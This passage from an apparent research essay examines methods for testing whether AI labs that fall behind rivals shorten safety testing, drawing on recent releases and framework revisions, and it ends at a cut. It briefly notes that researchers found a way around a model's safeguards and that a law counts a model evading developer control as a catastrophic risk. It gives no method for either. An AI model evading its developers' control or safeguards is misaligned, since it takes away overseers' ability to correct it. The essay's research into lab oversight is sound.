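Muse Spark's greater capability is the hardest explanation to rule out. Meta says the model's advanced reasoning is why it tested Muse Spark both before and after adding protections. If Muse Spark could also enable much more harm than Llama 4, Meta could have done far more safety work and still be taking as much risk as before.

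Meta's later models could help separate these explanations. By late October, Meta was at least 8 points behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index. If its tests get shorter while its leaders, the laws it faces and its policy on releasing weights stay the same, falling behind would be a likely reason.

### Laws that apply to every lab

During the same period, new laws changed what labs had to publish. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so the law may have required Meta's new section on loss of control. The EU AI Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

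Difference-in-differences would remove the effect of these laws only if they changed every lab by the same amount, but a minimum standard requires change only from labs that fall below it. Suppose a law requires a score of 60 on some scale of disclosure. A lab at 40 has to rise by 20 points, while a lab at 75 can stay where it is. If the first lab also caught up with the frontier that year, the method would attribute all 20 points to its catching up.

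The error is likely to matter if researchers compare Meta, which had a D before the change, with Anthropic or OpenAI. xAI is a better comparison on this point, because it faced the same laws and also started from a D. It stayed behind until August, and its grade fell while Meta's rose. That fits the idea that catching up makes a lab more careful, and suggests the laws alone didn't produce Meta's higher grade. But xAI's grade may have fallen partly because it refused to answer the institute's survey, and Meta's could have risen because of its new leaders.

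Researchers could also track only what labs do beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's documents make this easier because its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU law, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further than current law requires. If a lab that fell behind kept the first kind of document unchanged but weakened the second, a count of published frameworks would not show the change.

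### Parallel trends and anticipation

Difference-in-differences assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that if the lab hadn't lost ground, its conduct would have changed by the same amount as the comparison labs' conduct. Nobody can check this directly, because the lab did lose ground, but researchers can look at earlier releases to see whether the labs' conduct had been changing by similar amounts.

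Suppose the lab in the first illustration had tested its last three models for 36, 33 and 30 days, while the comparison labs stayed at 28. Before it lost ground, it was already cutting 3 more days per release than the others. If that trend had continued, it would have cut 9 days in the next period instead of 6, so only 3 of the remaining days would be an effect of its new position.

Parallel trends before the event are only limited evidence that two labs would have stayed parallel without it. A lab may have only two or three comparable releases from that period, too few to rule out a large difference in trend. The labs may also have moved together until something else changed, such as a new law that affected one of them more. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the same trend for years, the Hugging Face incident would still have made them diverge in the summer of 2026.

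*Anticipation* is a separate problem, because labs hear rumors about their rivals' models and may start to hurry before a rival overtakes them. Suppose the lab normally tested for 30 days but cut its last test before the event to 24 because it expected to lose its lead, and then tested the next model for 18. The measured change is −6 days, the same as at the comparison labs, so the estimate is zero. It misses the lab's haste because the 24-day test used as the baseline had already been shortened.

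OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than a week before Gemini 3 came out. If its leaders hurried GPT-5.1 because they knew a strong Google model was coming, GPT-5.1 is a poor baseline for GPT-5.2. Researchers could instead use GPT-5, from August 2025. It is less likely to have been hurried for that reason, but the longer gap leaves more time for other things to change. Internal messages that mention a rival's plans could show when the hurry began.

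Companies also prepare for new laws, usually months before the deadline, so a company's conduct just before a law takes effect may already reflect it. A study that compared Meta in December 2025 with Meta in April 2026 could miss much of the effect of California's rules, while one that started in April 2025 would include it.

### How much a few labs can prove

Even a sound comparison may be too small to rule out chance. Researchers can check this with a *permutation test*. They treat each lab in turn as if it were the one that had fallen behind, calculate the estimate each time, and count how many estimates are at least as extreme as the one for the lab that actually fell behind.

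In an invented example of six labs, Lab A lost ground and cut its testing by 12 days, while the other five cut theirs by an average of 6 days.

| Lab treated as affected | Change in testing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A (the real one) | −12 days | −6.0 |
| B | −9 | −2.4 |
| C | −7 | 0.0 |
| D | −6 | +1.2 |
| E | −5 | +2.4 |
| F | −3 | +4.8 |

Lab A has the most negative estimate of the six. If position had no effect and each lab was equally likely to fall behind, the lab that fell behind would have the most negative estimate one time in six. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the predicted direction, is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

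Six labs can't give a p-value lower than 1/6, so it would still be 1/6 if Lab A had stopped testing altogether. With one affected lab, researchers would need at least 20 labs in total to reach 0.05, and there aren't 20 labs near the frontier. More releases from the same six labs would make each lab's average more precise, but the minimum would stay at 1/6 because there would still be only six labs that could have been the affected one.

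More affected labs help a great deal. There are 84 ways to choose three labs from nine:

(9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84.

If the three labs that fell behind made the three largest cuts, the p-value is 1/84, or about 0.012. Even the fourth most extreme of the 84 combinations would give 4/84, just under 0.05.

These p-values are valid only if every lab was equally likely to fall behind. That is doubtful for AI labs, because money, age and past caution all influence which ones do. If young labs are both more likely to lose ground and more likely to cut their tests for other reasons, the p-value could be 1/84 even if position had no effect.

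Researchers also have to choose the affected labs before they know how the labs behaved. The code red attracted attention partly because reporters had heard that OpenAI was rushing. If someone picks the lab that cut its tests most out of six and then points out that it had recently lost ground, the calculation will give 1/6 every time. Because labs change places every few weeks, almost any lab that behaved badly will have recently lost ground to another.

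## Events outside a lab's control and a study built on them

Even when researchers follow one lab over time, whatever made it fall behind may also have changed how carefully it tests. They would learn more if chance decided which lab fell behind.

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts farm trials, where a researcher decides at random which plot gets which fertilizer, with most economic data, where people and firms choose for themselves. Labs choose much of what determines their position, including how much they spend and how long they test. But an outside event can sometimes set a lab back much as random assignment would, which makes it a *natural experiment*. A useful event meets these conditions:

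- It changes how far behind the lab is.
- The lab didn't cause it, and it didn't hit the lab because of how careful or careless the lab was.
- It affects the lab's risk-taking only by changing its position.

### How an instrument works

Economists call an event that meets these conditions an *instrument*. Imbens discusses a study in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging them to give patients flu vaccines. Comparing vaccinated patients with unvaccinated ones could mislead, since frail patients may be more likely to get the vaccine. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing patients whose doctors got the letter with patients whose doctors didn't.

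The comparison works only if the letter did nothing except increase vaccination. If it also prompted doctors to check their patients' hearts, researchers would mistake the effect of the checkups for an effect of the vaccine. The requirement that an instrument act through only one route is called the *exclusion restriction*. Data alone usually can't confirm it, so researchers have to know the event well enough to rule out other routes.

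For labs, the calculation is

effect of one more month behind = difference the event made to risk-taking / difference it made to months behind.

Suppose ten similar labs buy chips from two factories, and a flood closes one factory. The five labs that depend on it end up 3 months behind the frontier on average, and the other five end up 1 month behind. The first group tests its next models for 24 days and the second for 30. The estimate is (24 − 30) / (3 − 1), or 3 fewer days of testing for each extra month behind.

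If the chip shortage itself accounted for 2 of those 6 days, because the labs had too little computing power to run all their tests, only 4 days would come from position, and the true effect would be 2 days per month. This error is much larger when the event barely changes position. If the flood had put labs only 0.2 months further behind, those 2 days alone would look like an effect of 10 days per month. If it hadn't changed position at all, the calculation would require dividing by zero, as *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) points out.

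### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) described R1 as on par with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said R1 was cheaper than American models. Altman wrote, "we will pull up some releases," in a post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025).

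The events that followed look like good evidence that competition made labs less careful. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that researches questions online, on 2 February (*Introducing deep research*, 2025) and published the *Deep research System Card* (2025) 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took three weeks to publish a six-page model card, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites an April report in the Financial Times that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4.

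But R1 surprised every American lab at once, so none of them can serve as a comparison for what would have happened without it. Donald Trump also took office that day and rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) mentions both political changes and growing rivalry as possible reasons for weaker safety reporting.

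R1 drew level with o1, which reduced OpenAI's lead but didn't clearly put the leading labs behind. Google was late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it thought it was ahead, saying that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". R1 could also affect risk-taking without changing any lab's position. DeepSeek had published the weights, so attackers could already use a strong model without safeguards, and other labs had less reason to hold back similar ones.

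Launch dates and system cards are public, but reports of how long labs tested their models come from anonymous sources. OpenAI published its system card for deep research after launch, but the card describes safety work done before launch, so the delay doesn't mean the company skipped tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4 more than two years before o3, so it could have shortened its tests long before R1 came out.

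### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to get a license before giving foreigners access to them. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July.

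The order didn't put Anthropic behind its rivals, although its sudden effect on a single lab would otherwise seem ideal for a study. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 still scored one point above OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's leaders also knew that their withdrawn models were stronger than anything their rivals had released. By 1 September, the company's models held the top three places on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

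Anthropic's safeguards also played a part in the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things, so the order may have been bad luck. But outsiders can't check the government's reasons, because it hasn't published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

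The exclusion restriction clearly fails, because Anthropic had to satisfy the government regardless of its position in the race. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government more early access to future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce", which would give the company a reason to stay careful for some time.

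The order also made stricter oversight of other labs look likely. Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that a big question was whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Within two weeks OpenAI faced limits too, so it can't serve as an unaffected comparison lab.

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that company staff, governments and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. But it doesn't give the start and end dates of testing, which researchers would need to compare Fable 5 with Anthropic's next model.

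### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, at the government's request, and to everyone on 9 July. Fable 5 had returned on 1 July, so for eight days OpenAI's best generally available model was 5 points behind Anthropic's. But OpenAI's staff knew that GPT-5.6 was almost level with Fable 5, so this gap would hardly have made them feel behind.

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. A more dangerous model needs more testing even without government limits, so the limits are related to the conduct researchers want to explain.

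The limits also affected testing directly. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept testing during the preview, and that Altman said the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration. A study could mistake the testing and changes for an effect of falling behind. It also isn't clear that the delay was outside OpenAI's control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

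In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks. Those figures don't give the length of testing. With 10,000 chips, for example, 700,000 chip-hours would take about three days. One customer said he had been testing the model "for months", but he was trying it out as a product, not testing its safety.

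### Delays in chips, power and data centers

A late chip shipment or a failed power line could set back one lab without affecting its rivals. Such delays are promising for research because they often have nothing to do with a lab's attitude to safety. But a hasty lab might have more delays because it builds carelessly or depends on a single site. Researchers should therefore include delays caused by events like a flood at a supplier and exclude those caused by construction mistakes.

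The delay also has to be long enough to make a lab fall behind. A rich lab can rent chips elsewhere, so the results would mostly apply to labs that can't. Even those labs might not fall behind until months later, when they would have finished training their next models.

The main difficulty is that safety tests need chips too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers complain that measuring AI models' hacking skills takes ever more computing power. A lab short of chips may therefore test less even if it is still ahead. A shortage can also make a lab look careful. When labs were holding back models in August 2026, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) suggested that they might simply have run out of computing capacity.

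Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring things that need few chips, such as how soon a lab publishes its system card. Listed companies have to tell investors about delays that seriously affect their business, so some of these events will be easy to date. But without testing dates from the labs, researchers couldn't tell whether a delay had changed the labs' conduct.

### A study to register before the next event

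None of these events can settle the question, but researchers can prepare for a better one, and they should publish their study plan before it happens. Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment shows why, since the result in its title came from a later search for patterns. Patterns would be even easier to find by chance in a study of labs, because there are few labs and many ways to measure their conduct.

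The plan could look like this:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Labs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Event | An outside cause, unrelated to safety, that delays one lab's next model by at least two months |
| Position | Months behind the strongest rival on two capability indexes, dating each model from the end of training |
| Main outcome | Days of safety testing before most staff can use the model |
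| Other outcomes | System-card delay, days of outside testing, and safeguards relative to capability |
| Window | The last model tested before the event and the first one whose tests the lab plans after it, within a year |
| Comparison | The other four labs over the same period |
| Result against the claim | The data rule out a cut of 6 days or more in testing |

These five labs are all subject to American law and have published safety frameworks. A panel that knows nothing about the labs' later conduct should decide whether an event qualifies. If the delay puts another lab in first place, the researchers should repeat the analysis without that lab, because its position has changed too. They should also check that the delayed lab fell behind, because otherwise the event provides little evidence about the claim.

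The study counts testing as over once most staff can use the model, because a model can do harm inside a company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported. The study excludes models that were already in testing when the event happened. OpenAI, for example, launched deep research less than two weeks after R1 came out, so it must have planned much of the testing before R1's release.

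The plan needs one main outcome because each extra outcome adds another chance of a false positive. With four independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, at least one would look significant 19% of the time even if position had no effect.

The other outcomes can still help explain the result. For outside testing, researchers should record usage limits as well as days of testing, because testers told Axios that they often share one connection with a cap on requests. For safeguards, an outside team could attack each model with the same budget, and researchers could compare the remaining risk.

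Researchers could also check whether the delayed lab weakened its safety framework. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through their revisions. Because 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, researchers would have to show that the delayed lab weakened its framework more than the others did. Zhu's coding relied on Anthropic's Claude models, with no second human coder, so researchers should have people check a sample before using it to compare Anthropic with its rivals.

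A 6-day cut would be 20% of a 30-day testing period. If the 95% confidence interval excluded a cut that large, the claim would fail for the effect size the study was designed to detect. If the interval included both a 6-day cut and no change, the result would be inconclusive. Researchers should also say in advance that longer testing by delayed labs would count against the claim, so that nobody can explain it away.

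### How many events the study would need

Each event gives one estimate, which is the change in testing at the delayed lab minus the average change at the other four. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to position, the change in a lab's testing time from one model to the next has a standard deviation of 8 days. The *standard deviation* measures how far values typically fall from their average. If the labs vary independently, the standard deviation of each estimate is

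8 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 8.9 days.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the number of events is about

7.85 × (8.9 / effect in days)² + 2.

The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% targets, and the 2 allows for estimating the variation from the data. The formula assumes that the events are independent and the changes follow a bell curve.

| True cut in testing | Events needed |
|---|---|
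| 12 days | 7 |
| 6 days | 20 |
| 3 days | 72 |
| 1.5 days | About 280 |

If two good events happened every year, collecting 20 would take ten years. Short delays would not help much. If a two-month delay causes a 6-day cut and the effect is proportional, a two-week delay causes a 1.5-day cut, and researchers would need about 280 such events.

The figure of 8 days for how much testing times normally vary is a guess, because labs don't publish those times. If the true figure were 4 days, seven events would be enough to detect a 6-day cut. Researchers could ask labs for the true figure before any event happens, to work out how many events the study needs.

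The permutation test described earlier could reach significance with only two events. If each of the five labs was equally likely to be delayed, the delayed lab would make the largest cut both times by chance in only 4% of studies. With a true effect of 6 days and a standard deviation of 8, it would do so in only about 17% of studies. Two events could therefore confirm a very large effect but would usually miss a moderate one like this.

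Researchers could collect events faster by including rivals' surprise releases, such as Gemini 3. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led its index for much more than three months, so there could be 20 changes of leader in about five years. But a rival's release can also justify less testing, because a weaker model adds less danger once a stronger one is public.

### What labs would have to disclose

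Testing dates are the most important missing data. For each model, labs would have to disclose when training ended, when safety testing began and ended, and when staff and customers first got access. Researchers would also need each lab's own capability scores from the time.

| Data | Existing source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and internal-use dates | Labs' occasional statements | Exact dates for every model |
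| Outside testing | System cards and testers' own records | Days of access and usage limits |
| Framework changes | California law, the EU code of practice and Zhu's collection | A complete list of changes from each lab |
| Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | System cards and voluntary government tests | Comparable results for every lab |
| Position as the lab saw it | Internal test scores | Access for researchers |

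California requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither rule requires a company to list every changed commitment, and estimates that companies' own accounts don't clearly identify 64% of material changes. Researchers therefore have to compare the old and new texts themselves. Companies could conveniently publish the testing dates in the report that California requires with each new frontier model.

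The American government may already have some of these dates. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before their trusted partners get access, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. But the government uses a classified process to decide which models count, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials declined to publish the framework they finished in August.

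Outside testers know how much time they had to test a model, but they depend on labs for access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing group Metr, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". Labs could fix this by giving testers the right, in every testing contract, to publish their dates and usage limits. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI has called for greater visibility and mandatory incident reporting for models used inside the companies.

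Labs may object that testing dates would reveal their release plans to rivals, so they could give the dates to an independent auditor as each stage begins, and the auditor could release them a year later. This would also stop a lab from seeing the results and then redefining when testing began. A law requiring all five labs to take part would produce better evidence than a voluntary scheme, because if only the careful labs agreed, the study would leave out the ones most likely to cut their tests.

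## What safety policies and insiders say about rivals

Until labs disclose their testing dates, researchers can use documents and testimony to study directly how labs respond to rivals. A memo showing that a lab cut its tests because a rival had pulled ahead would be better evidence than a table of grades, but most of the available documents are weaker than that.

### How much a document can prove

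A document supports the claim only if researchers would have been less likely to find it had position made no difference. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding the document if position matters / chance of finding it if position doesn't matter).

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks it equally likely that being behind does and doesn't make labs reckless. The analyst then reads a safety framework that lets the lab relax its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones. Perhaps 90% of labs would write such a clause if being behind made them reckless, and 70% would write it even if it didn't, because companies like to keep their options open. That ratio of about 1.3 raises the analyst's confidence that being behind makes labs reckless from 50% to 56%. If the analyst instead finds a memo ordering a week less testing because a rival has pulled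 ahead, the chance of finding it might be 20% if being behind makes labs reckless and 2% if it doesn't, which raises confidence from 50% to 91%.

The memo also describes conduct, while the clause only permits a lab to relax its safeguards. A lab may never use such a clause, or it may relax its safeguards without one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, describes a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global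 catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones, such as protecting its model weights from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts from a lower standard and promises more only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

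The promises to delay in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. This version dates from July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, and no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
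| Rivals have such models or soon will, and all of them have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Rivals have such models or soon will, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Even in the last case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

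### Reasons for the change and criticism of it

Anthropic's main reason for not committing to stop alone is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

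Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave further reasons in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarize. He thought strong enough regulation was unlikely and that no company could currently achieve the highest level of security. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

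Only some of these reasons are about competition. A lab with no rivals would also struggle to meet an impossible security standard, although it could wait for years while it tried. Because safeguards are costly, a lab would have an incentive to deny that a model is dangerous even without competition, though competition strengthens that incentive.

Critics accuse Anthropic of changing the terms of its promise to pause. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Some critics also say the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

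Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. But they still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other labs will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

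Anthropic weakened its promise over these years as its competitive position improved. It trailed OpenAI when it wrote the first version and was at or near the top when it wrote the third. If being behind were the main reason for weak promises, the promise should have started weak and grown stronger. However, the promise had also become much harder to keep. In 2023, the most dangerous capabilities seemed far off, so a promise to stop before reaching them required little of the company. By 2026, keeping it could have meant stopping soon. The three versions are therefore a poor measure of whether Anthropic itself became less careful.

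### Similar clauses at other labs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

That clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring labs to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make such practices official.

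In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from a rival could in principle have kept Meta's own model out of that category. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

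If every lab had a clause like OpenAI's, trailing labs could use it more often, because the first lab to build a dangerous kind of model can't cite a rival's release. Using the clause isn't necessarily reckless if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

But the effect can build up. Suppose one lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards that stop 60% of attacks, and a second lab cites that release to weaken its own safeguards, so that they stop 70% of attacks instead of 95%. Attackers who were using the first model gain little. If a regulator then forces the first lab to fix its safeguards, the second lab's model becomes the easier one to attack. Researchers should therefore check whether labs restore their safeguards once the rival they cited has fixed its own.

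### Leaders respond to rivals too

Labs at or near the front wrote most of these clauses. The clauses are evidence that those labs take rivals into account, but they don't show that being behind changes how a lab behaves. The claim is about trailing labs like DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, which have no published frameworks to compare.

Anthropic's policy closely matches one of the race models, the version by Armstrong and colleagues in which every team knows the others' capabilities. In that model, the leader can be careful and still win only if it is far enough ahead of the second team. Anthropic likewise promises more when it has a clear lead. When it lacks a clear lead over a careless rival, it makes the same promise whether it is slightly ahead, level or far behind. The policy therefore supports the idea that a narrow lead reduces caution, but gives no reason to expect caution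 to fall further once a lab is behind.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for common rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company warns that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and it wants every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits. OpenAI was near the lead when it began making this argument, and a leading lab has as much reason to make it as one that is behind.

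Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which a lab's good practices attract talent and customers and so push other labs to copy them. He says this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If Anthropic's leaders believe this, they would expect falling behind to reduce their influence on other labs, which would give them a reason to hurry even if the company had plenty of money.

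Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab in second place could raise other labs' safety standards without speeding up the race for more capable AI. He also thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low to justify speeding up that race. Amodei's belief is convenient, since it makes commercial success part of the company's safety mission, but it is still relevant evidence because leaders act on convenient beliefs too. In his essay, though, Amodei predicts how Anthropic would see the loss of its lead, which doesn't show what the company would do.

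The Risk Reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months, could eventually provide evidence of how it behaves. Researchers could count how often Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk rivals already create, and compare periods when it leads with periods when it trails. If it made this argument more often after falling behind, that would suggest it was accepting risks it had previously refused, provided its models hadn't become more dangerous in the meantime.

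### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in this area, so the restriction fits the idea that a lab is careful when it is ahead.

It also fits the idea that Anthropic is careful whether it is ahead or behind. The company had held back its first Claude model in 2022, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because Claude was then better than anything available to the public. In both cases, Anthropic showed restraint when a release would have introduced a new capability. Neither case shows what it would do with a dangerous model that only matched what a rival was already selling.

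Anthropic held back a model over a danger that its main safety policy no longer mentioned. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy had removed all references to cyber operations less than two months earlier. A study that used policy texts to measure caution would have recorded the removal but not the restriction.

The restriction ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had comparable hacking ability, didn't reach its first customers until 26 June. If Anthropic had been holding back only because it had a lead, it would probably have waited longer. The timing fits better with Anthropic waiting until its safeguards were ready. However, Anthropic may have expected OpenAI's model and wanted to release first.

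### A six-week delay

Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, this time by delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage from Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

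He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the delay could use up half of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic was barely ahead of OpenAI in late October, so the delay could have used up an even larger share.

Anthropic also announced an experimental rule that would slow it down after training. For each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

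This is better evidence than a clause because it concerns something Anthropic says it is doing. It counts against the view that a close race always prevents a lab from slowing down. It also fits poorly with the executive's February remark about rivals blazing ahead, since Anthropic delayed its training without waiting for a promise from anyone else. OpenAI had paused its training in the summer and again in September. But these were short delays by labs near the top, so they don't show whether a lab six months behind would do the same.

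Anthropic had other reasons to announce a delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. If investors thought the delay would protect the business, it may have been a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggested. Outsiders also don't know when training would have started otherwise. A company waiting for chips could describe part of the wait as a safety measure.

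Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. To judge between them, researchers would need a list of all the decisions where safety and revenue conflicted, including those that Anthropic has no reason to publicize.

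### Testimony from former employees

Employees can describe decisions that never appear in a policy, but the ones who leave and talk to reporters are not typical of the staff. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees think it tests too little. In one year, 20% of these critics leave, compared with 5% of the other 900, so 20 of the 65 leavers (31%) are critics. If half of those 20 speak publicly but only one in 15 of the other leavers does, reporters will hear from ten critics and three others. Critics would then make up 77% of those speaking publicly, though they were only 10% of the staff.

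The remaining 90% could still be wrong. People who stay may own shares whose value depends on the next release, and those who were most worried may already have left. The fact that most employees are satisfied is therefore weak evidence that a lab is careful.

Contracts also affect which labs' problems become public. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticizing a company, in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also lets staff report violations anonymously. A lab that silences its former employees will draw fewer public complaints than an equally careless lab that lets them talk, so counting complaints would make the first lab look safer.

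Testimony is more useful when it describes a particular decision that other evidence can confirm. The accounts of how Google lowered its fairness standard before launching Bard are a good example, because reporters also had internal documents. They describe what Google did after a rival had publicly overtaken it, but they cover only one case.

Vaguer accounts, such as former xAI employees' complaints about missing safety standards or the reported requests to delay GPT-5.2, are harder to use because they don't compare how a lab acts when it is ahead and when it is behind.

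Falling behind changes who leaves a lab, so researchers can't assume that the bias in former employees' public accounts will largely cancel out when they compare accounts from before and after. Some employees leave because their shares have lost value or a rival offers more interesting work, and they may have little to say about safety. Others may say they left over safety when a failing product had more to do with it.

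Anonymous surveys of everyone at a lab would avoid much of this problem. An outside organization could ask staff every three months whether the latest model had enough testing and whether managers had cited a rival as a reason to hurry. It should survey the same people each time, including those who have left, so that departures don't skew the results. If their answers worsened after a rival overtook the lab, and answers at other labs didn't, that would be stronger evidence than any clause in a safety framework.

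## Evidence on trailing competitors in other fields

There are too few AI labs, and too few records of how they test, to measure precisely how being behind affects them. Other kinds of competition have hundreds or thousands of participants, and their rankings can change every week or every few minutes. Studies of these competitions can show whether people and companies tend to take more risk when they are behind. They also show how easily a poor measure of risk can produce a false result.

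### Mutual funds and a result that disappeared

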